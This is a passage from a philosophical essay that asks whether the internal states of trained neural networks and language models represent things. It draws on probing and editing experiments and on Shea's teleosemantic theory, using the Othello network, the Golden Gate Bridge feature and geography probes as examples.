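In an earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract method but differ in detail. Each circle narrows down the possible sums, and the circles together leave only one, much as the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 together identify any whole number below 12. If this is right, whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how much detail we include. The claim that the circles represent numbers is secure on every account, but claims about the intermediate steps are less secure, and Shea's theory needs those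 claims to assign contents to the intermediate states.

### Edits that test contents in language models

Researchers apply the same two techniques to language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text. A model needs to track whether the subject is singular or plural to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that when Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations in 2022, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

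Millière and Buckner also describe a way to test whether a model has misrepresented something. Suppose the model gives a plural verb to a singular subject. If it did so because it represented the subject as plural, a probe should decode *plural* from its activations, and changing only that information to *singular* should correct the verb. They offer this as an illustration, not a completed experiment. The test would be demanding because it starts from a mistake the model made without interference. They acknowledge that it also requires a prior view about what the state is supposed to represent, since the plural reading would not otherwise count as an error.

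Researchers can strengthen a content as well as erase it. Yetman describes work from 2024 by Templeton and colleagues, who used a second network to break down the activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into features. They labeled one of these as brain sciences. When asked for the most interesting science, the model normally answered "physics", but when they fixed this feature at a high value, it answered "neuroscience". This is the direction of change one would predict from the label. They also fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its original value. The model then brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and described itself as the bridge.

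These results support the labels, but like the experiment with mice and sugar water, they leave some alternatives open. A feature with the content *talk about the Golden Gate Bridge* would have much the same effect as one that represented the bridge. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases where a model has to use information about the bridge without mentioning it, such as working out which city someone is in.

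### When a probe finds the wrong thing

A probe may succeed because the property it predicts is obvious from the text. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes on a language model to identify a user's age, gender, education and social status from a conversation, with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg trained a simple classifier on the words of the same conversations, without access to the model, and it scored 92% to 98%. The "users" were AI systems playing roles, and their messages made these attributes clear. As Garg says, the probes' accuracy therefore does not show whether the model represents its user.

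A probe may also track something that merely correlates with the intended property. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. They trained one probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on statements that one number is smaller than another. In the smaller of two models, it was right only 7% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time. We would expect this if the probe had learned to detect that the first number was larger, since that makes the first kind of statement true and the second kind false.

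When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on both kinds of statement together, this shortcut no longer worked. The new probe got 97% right on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. Garg found that a classifier given only the wording of the statements did no better than chance on this second test. So the activations contain something much closer to *true* than to *the first number is larger*. Researchers separated the two contents by varying them independently, as one could do with *number* and *area* in the monkey's case.

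Yetman points out that a probe that tracks a correlate of the intended property still shows that the activations carry some information about that property. But this establishes only the first condition, since any state carries information about many things it doesn't represent.

### When an edit creates the effect

An edit can also mislead, because it can put a network into a state that it never enters by itself. Suppose that a network has two units, u and v. Unit u is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, but no later unit depends on it. Unit v affects the output, but it is always 0. A probe that reads u + v will identify the colour every time, because of u. If researchers then edit the activations so that the probe reports white instead of black, they might subtract 1 from each unit:

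(1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).

The probe's reading goes from 1 to −1, and the output changes because v has changed. The state appears to pass both of Yetman's tests, even though the network never uses the colour of the disc. This happens because the edit altered v as well as the unit that carries the information.

One precaution is to use only activations that occur in normal operation, for instance by copying them from a run with a white disc into a run with a black one. In this example, that would change u and leave v at 0, and the output would stay the same. Another precaution, which Yetman takes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, is to check that the edit doesn't change the readings of probes for other properties.

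This worry is stronger for some results than for others. Setting a feature to ten times its original value may well push a model into a state it never otherwise enters, so output identifying the model as the Golden Gate Bridge is weak evidence about what the feature normally does. The Othello edits were also artificial. In one case Li and colleagues describe, the network restored the original disc in the layer after the first edit. But the edits produced almost exactly the right list of moves in thousands of cases, on many kinds of boards. An accidental effect of an edit could easily disrupt the network's predictions, but it would be very unlikely to make them match the legal moves on the edited board.

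Finding no effect can also be misleading, as the experiments on monkeys' parietal cortex showed. This problem is easier to deal with in a network because researchers can rerun the same input with one possible cause removed, then another, then both, and the network doesn't learn or recover between runs.

### Several explanations of one network

Even if every probe and edit is sound, more than one explanation may fit the results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and check every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that one part could have several interpretations.

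A stricter standard, known as causal alignment or causal abstraction, pairs each step of a proposed algorithm with some part of the network's activity and requires that changing one have the same effect as changing the other. In tests, several algorithms met this standard for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activity.

Suppose, for example, that a network has two inputs and should switch on its output when exactly one of them is on. It has two internal units, h₁ and h₂, and the output is on when h₁ − h₂ is greater than 0.

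| Inputs that are on | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Off |
| One | 1 | 0 | On |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Off |

According to one explanation, h₁ represents that at least one input is on, h₂ represents that both are, and the network computes whether the first is true and the second is false. According to another, the two units together represent how many inputs are on, and the network computes whether that number is odd. Both explanations always correctly predict the effect of copying both units' values from one run into another.

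The two explanations differ in their predictions only if someone sets h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 1. The first correctly predicts that the output will be off. The second makes no prediction, because no number of inputs corresponds to that combination. But this is the kind of edit we have most reason to distrust. The network never enters this state by itself, so a defender of the second explanation can fairly say that the explanation was never meant to cover it.

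The ambiguity does little harm in this example, because anyone who knows whether at least one input is on and whether both are on also knows how many are on. Shea accepts similarly small ambiguities in the case of the monkeys and the coloured dots. Ambiguity is more serious when the explanations predict different responses to new inputs, as *true* and *the first number is larger* do, but researchers can then test the explanations on those inputs.

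Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks with very simple tasks, so it is hard to know how far their findings extend. A larger network has many more parts and combinations of activity that could happen to match a given algorithm, but a richer task also gives a wrong explanation many more chances to fail. A rival account of the Othello network would have to predict the right moves after edits to squares all over the board, at every stage of the game, and few accounts could do that unless they closely resembled the one Nanda and colleagues give. Yet the original account in terms of black and white passed that test, and researchers replaced it only after someone thought of a better description and tried it.

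## What trained neural networks show about theories of content

Artificial neural networks can help separate theories of content that appeal to history from those that appeal only to present correlations. Studies of animals can't easily do this. Researchers can find out what data a network received and what its training rewarded, and they can train hundreds of networks on one task to see which internal features they share.

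### Clusters of activity

Shea's first theory of content, in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), was about trained networks that sort things into categories. The person who trains such a network decides what its output units mean, but nobody decides what happens in the hidden layers between input and output. Shea argued that trained networks often classify new samples correctly, and that this success needs an explanation. He made this point in reply to the sceptical view that the network has only memorised which answer goes with which input.

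Researchers had often assumed that each hidden unit represents some feature of the input. But a single unit often responds to a mix of unrelated features, and the mixes may be quite different in a second network trained on the same task. Shea proposed that the vehicles of content are instead clusters of activity patterns. Suppose that a layer has two units, and that some samples produce the patterns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), which form one cluster, while others produce (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8), which form another. If a new sample produces (0.85, 0.15), it will affect the next layer much as the first group does, because similar patterns have similar effects.

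On Shea's theory, a cluster in a network's hidden layer represents the property that its samples share and that distinguishes them from samples in other clusters, provided this property is relevant to the network's final classification. One of his examples is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Its hidden layer separated vowels from consonants, although its training only specified individual sounds. If a consonant produced activity in a vowel cluster, the hidden layer would misrepresent it as a vowel, even if the network happened to give the right output.

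This is an early version of the argument from successful explanation to content. The network succeeds with new samples, the clusters are the internal evidence, and the shared property explains why the same steps keep working. The argument can also fail, as Shea shows with a network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs but did very badly on a new batch. The original photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and those without in the afternoon, and the network had learned to respond to the light. The researchers apparently never published this case, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence.

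The hidden layer's content depends on the meaning of the outputs, which comes from the trainer's intentions. Shea suggested that evolved purposes could play the trainer's role in an animal. So even his earliest theory took the standard of success from outside the network. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) still treats patterns across a whole layer as the vehicles of content in deep networks, because he thinks these patterns explain how a network performs the task it was trained to do.

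### Does the arrangement of clusters matter?

According to structural theories developed by Paul Churchland and by Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, the distances between clusters help to determine what a network represents. In a network that recognises colours, for example, the pattern for red might be closer to the pattern for purple than to the one for green. Shea disagreed. He used distances to identify the clusters, but held that the clusters in two networks could have the same contents even if they were arranged differently.

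Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, tested these ideas with a method that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had introduced in 2000. It measures the distance between every pair of points in one network, does the same in another, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of distances. Suppose that three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, have points in each network:

| Network | Ann to Ben | Ann to Cal | Ben to Cal |
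|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Networks 1 and 2 have a correlation of 1 because they arrange the people the same way on different scales. Networks 1 and 3 have a correlation of −1. All three could still recognise everyone perfectly.

Townsend trained 250 networks to recognise people in photographs, using one set of 10 people and another of 15. The networks got between 91% and 99% right on photographs they had not seen. The table gives the average correlation between networks for the first set of people, then for the second.

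| Points compared | Networks with 5 to 25 hidden units | Networks with 80 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.88 |
| Each person's average | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.81, 0.82 |

The smaller networks grouped the photographs in similar ways, which is enough to produce a high correlation across all photographs, but they arranged the people in almost entirely different ways. If these networks represented the same people, a shared arrangement can't explain why they had the same contents. The larger networks did share an arrangement, though it is unclear what it corresponded to. Townsend doubted that people's judgments of which faces were most alike would match the networks' results.

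The results for colour were more favourable to structural theories. Townsend trained 660 networks to sort colour chips by hue, lightness or saturation, using measurements of the light the chips reflected. The networks' arrangement of the categories closely matched a standard system for describing human colour judgements, with average correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. The training treated the categories as unrelated labels, yet networks that sorted by hue tended to put yellow closer to red than to blue.

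Townsend concludes that the results support structural theories and contradict Shea's claim that relations between clusters don't matter. This conclusion is too strong, because Shea can accept that the colours have a consistent arrangement and deny that it is part of what the clusters represent. Townsend acknowledges that the networks don't explicitly use the relations between categories, so the arrangement is like the height order of the vervet monkeys' alarm calls, a real match that isn't used. The arrangement may also come partly from the input, since similar colours reflect similar light. A network that had to judge which of two colours was more like a third would be a better test, because it could use the distances between clusters.

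Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as AI models grow, their internal structures become more alike because they are all approximating the structure of the same reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between two models doesn't settle what either represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches, and that much of the reported similarity disappeared when they corrected for this.

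### A city or the words about it

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from language models' activations. Suppose a model has an internal state that varies with the location of whichever city the text mentions. When the text mentions Warsaw, this state might represent where Warsaw is, or only how people use the word "Warsaw". People often mention Warsaw together with Poland and nearby cities, so patterns in text partly reflect geography, and a state that tracked only those patterns would also correlate with location.

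Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of them. It can send a sensible reply about coconuts, but it has never connected the word with a coconut. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

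Whether a system understands things is a different question from whether its internal states represent something. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some language models have states that refer to things in the world, but they don't claim that these models understand language or have minds. In a later summary, they add that having such states doesn't make a system conscious. Conversely, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a system could understand things without its states being directed at the world.

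Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state refers to something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying this information helped the system. The information can pass through many people before it reaches the system. People who write about Warsaw have usually been there or learned about it from others, and a language model learns from what they write. Most people know about quarks and ancient cities indirectly too.

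People often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so a word is a poor sign that the thing it names is nearby. This is less of a problem for a city's location, which is the same wherever people write about it, so the first condition is fairly easy to meet. But the state also carries information about patterns in text, so we can't use this condition to determine which of the two it represents.

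### Using relations between states

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Shea's account of structural correspondence to this problem. A match between a model's states and the map determines content only if the model's processing responds to the relations between those states and the model's success depends on how well those states match the map.

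Some evidence suggests that processing in language models does respond to such relations. Merullo and colleagues studied how models name capital cities. At certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activations, and without this step it would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it tended towards "Beijing". The edit had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector can't be the whole mechanism. Williams suggests that the model may work out the difference between the states for a country and its capital, then apply the same difference to another country.

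Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that relations between vehicles represent relations between things only if some operation uses them, and explains how the design of LLMs makes such relations usable. An attention head, which determines which earlier words the model draws on, compares two vectors by calculating their dot product, the same operation that described the responses of the macaques' face neurons. The result depends on how the vectors are related and affects what the model does next. Older recurrent networks compress the text so far into a single state and have no operation that compares one word's vector with another's.

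He also thinks that one model can contain several kinds of vehicle. A direction in the space of activations may represent a feature, the distance between two activations may represent a relation, and the codes for individual words may be arbitrary labels. So it may be a mistake to ask whether a language model as a whole represents things structurally. But even if an attention head uses the distance between the states for two cities, that distance could represent kilometres or how often people mention them together. To decide which, we need to know what counts as success.

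### What counts as success at predicting text

Most language models begin with pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Suppose that in this text, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney" 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of p and "Canberra" the rest, its average penalty under the usual scoring rule is

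L = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when p is 0.7. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 would have a penalty of about 1.64, even though Canberra is the capital.

Pre-training feedback rewards probable continuations, so producing them is one of the model's task functions in Shea's sense. This feedback does not make giving true answers a task function. To illustrate the difference, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most go on writing "Warsaw". A model that says "Warsaw" would then fail if its task were to answer correctly, but succeed if its task were to predict text.

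Shea also allows task functions to come from design. A company might pre-train a model because it wants a source of correct information, which could make answering correctly one of the model's functions despite the way training scores it. But this function would depend on the designers' thoughts.

Some of a model's internal states could represent the world even if the model's only task is to predict text. Williams gives the example of a model imitating someone who is bad at geography. It might first work out the right capital, then adjust its answer to suit the speaker. Representing the facts would help it predict what both experts and beginners write. Or it might go straight from the input words to the output words, without any step that tracks the facts.

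Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on prediction alone may be enough for a network's internal states to represent the world in restricted domains such as board games. The Othello network is a good example, because the state of the board determines which moves can come next. Geography is a weaker case, since the next word also depends on what the writer knows and wants to say. Still, a single state for a city's location could help a model predict what people write about its climate, its time zone and the length of a flight from Berlin. If one state does help with all of these, saying that it represents location gives a single explanation for predictions that a list of word patterns would explain separately. But saying that it summarizes the words that accompany the city's name might also explain them all.

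### What fine-tuning adds

Developers usually fine-tune a language model, training it further to make it helpful and accurate. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. Williams argues that this gives a model tasks that concern the world, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière. If raters reject an answer because it is false, its falsehood helps explain why the model stops giving it. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, a state can refer to Warsaw's location if it survives this training because it carries information about where Warsaw is.

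*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that a teleosemantic theory needs functions directed at particular things in the world. Training could give a model's internal states such functions because it works through particular answers. If a model's answers about Warsaw improved because a certain state came to track Warsaw's location more closely, that state's function would be specific enough to make it about Warsaw, even though a general function of giving true answers might seem too broad.

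*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more serious objection, that pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects their states towards what people believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly argues that language models derive their connection to the world from human raters.

Shea's treatment of the frog seems to support this objection. Once the frog has snapped up some food, the food's colour makes no difference to whether the frog gets fed. Similarly, if raters rely only on their beliefs, then once an answer matches those beliefs, its truth makes no difference to whether they approve it:

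P(approved | matches belief, true) = P(approved | matches belief, false).

If most raters thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, they would train the model to say so.

However, the same reasoning would apply to the monkey choosing between two buckets. If a trainer miscounted the objects, the reward would follow the trainer's belief instead of the true number, yet nobody concludes that the monkey's neurons represent what the trainer believes. The raters' case also differs from the frog's. An object's dark colour doesn't make it nutritious, whereas the fact that Canberra is the capital helps to explain why informed raters believe that it is, and therefore why they approve of answers that say so.

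The best answer probably depends on the training. If raters check answers against an atlas, the facts explain which answers training keeps about as well as the number of objects explains the monkey's rewards. But if raters share a mistaken belief and never check it, that belief explains the result better than the facts do. Human opinion matters less in some newer systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots trained on images, language and movement together, where training keeps some internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

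Cojocariu also argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolved to feed and flee, and that it explains much less about systems selected for producing adequate language. Most of the evidence for teleosemantic theories does come from animals. But Shea already counts learning as a source of functions, so he would need a further reason to exclude learning from language.

The accounts give different answers about the state that varies with a city's location:

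| Account | After pre-training only | After fine-tuning for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | Location or text patterns, depending on which match explains good prediction | The same test applies, but there is more reason to expect location |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Possibly location, though the case is stronger for board games | Location, if training kept the state because it carried that information |
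| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Which words occur together | What people believe about the location |

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from the leading theories of representation: the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models write, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of things such as colours, and result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the models represent the world, but leave open whether the models act in a stable enough way to have beliefs and desires.

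This argument draws on several theories, so it doesn't fail if one of them is wrong. It makes a good case that language models represent something. But it makes a weaker case that a particular state represents a city's location, since a state that tracked patterns in text could also carry information about the city, affect the output, match the structure of the map and result from selection. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that there are still questions about which things in the world the models represent.

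### When an explanation and a theory disagree

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes a standard explanation of why language models succeed, that they represent certain features of the world and use these representations to generate text. Suppose that, according to an explanation of this kind, a state represents location, while a theory of content implies that it represents only patterns in text. The words researchers choose to describe the state shouldn't determine which is right, as the objection about circularity showed. The explanation is evidence against the theory only if it predicts things that an explanation in terms of text can't.

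A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues gives preliminary evidence about what models' internal states represent. They used probes to find how two models' activations varied with latitude and longitude, then changed the activations to match each city's true position more or less closely. Making the match worse made the models much worse at identifying which country a city was in. Improving it helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing nearly as well as they could.

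Williams notes two limitations. The models had only been pre-trained, so the researchers should have measured success by how well the models predicted text, not by whether their answers were true. The researchers also didn't test whether a closer match to patterns in text would have mattered more than a closer match to the world. Williams proposes adjusting the two matches separately, which is possible because patterns in text sometimes differ from the facts. For example, texts may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital.

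Suppose a model answers 70% of geography questions correctly. One edit makes the arrangement of its internal states for cities fit the map better, and its score rises to 80%. Another edit of the same size makes the arrangement fit patterns in text better, and the score rises to only 72%. On Williams's proposal, this would be evidence that the states represent locations, provided the model's task is to answer correctly.

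That condition matters. Suppose the first edit also made the model worse at predicting what people actually write, and the second made it better. The same pair of edits would then favour *location* by one measure of success and *text patterns* by the other. We can't determine from the experiment which measure to use, because that depends on the model's training and on how training creates functions according to a given theory.

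Researchers could avoid this problem by changing the state for Warsaw to the value it would have if Warsaw were in southern Spain, much as Li and colleagues edited the Othello network to represent boards that no legal game could reach. If later steps treat the state as a location, the model should change its answers about Warsaw's climate, its nearest coast and the direction of Berlin, and the new answers should be consistent with each other. If the state summarises the words that usually accompany "Warsaw", the answers should instead shift towards those for cities that people write about in similar ways. The researchers would need to choose a new location where the nearby cities differ from the cities that people write about in similar ways, and check that the edit did not change other information about Warsaw.

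The right content might be neither a city's location nor a pattern in text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that language models may divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts, because their training is so unlike human learning. A state might track a mixture of a city's location, language and wealth because that mixture is useful for predicting text. Researchers who tested only for location and text patterns could then pick the better of two wrong answers, much as the researchers who first studied the Othello network settled on black and white discs.

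If the answers about Warsaw did change together as the map predicts, we should reject any theory that the model uses only patterns in text. Someone who thinks content depends on training history could still accept that the model uses information about location but deny that the state represents it. The remaining disagreement would be about what counts as an error. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, nothing inside the model would change, so editing its internal states could not show whether the answer "Warsaw" had become a mistake. That depends on whether training gave the model the task of stating facts or only of predicting what people write.
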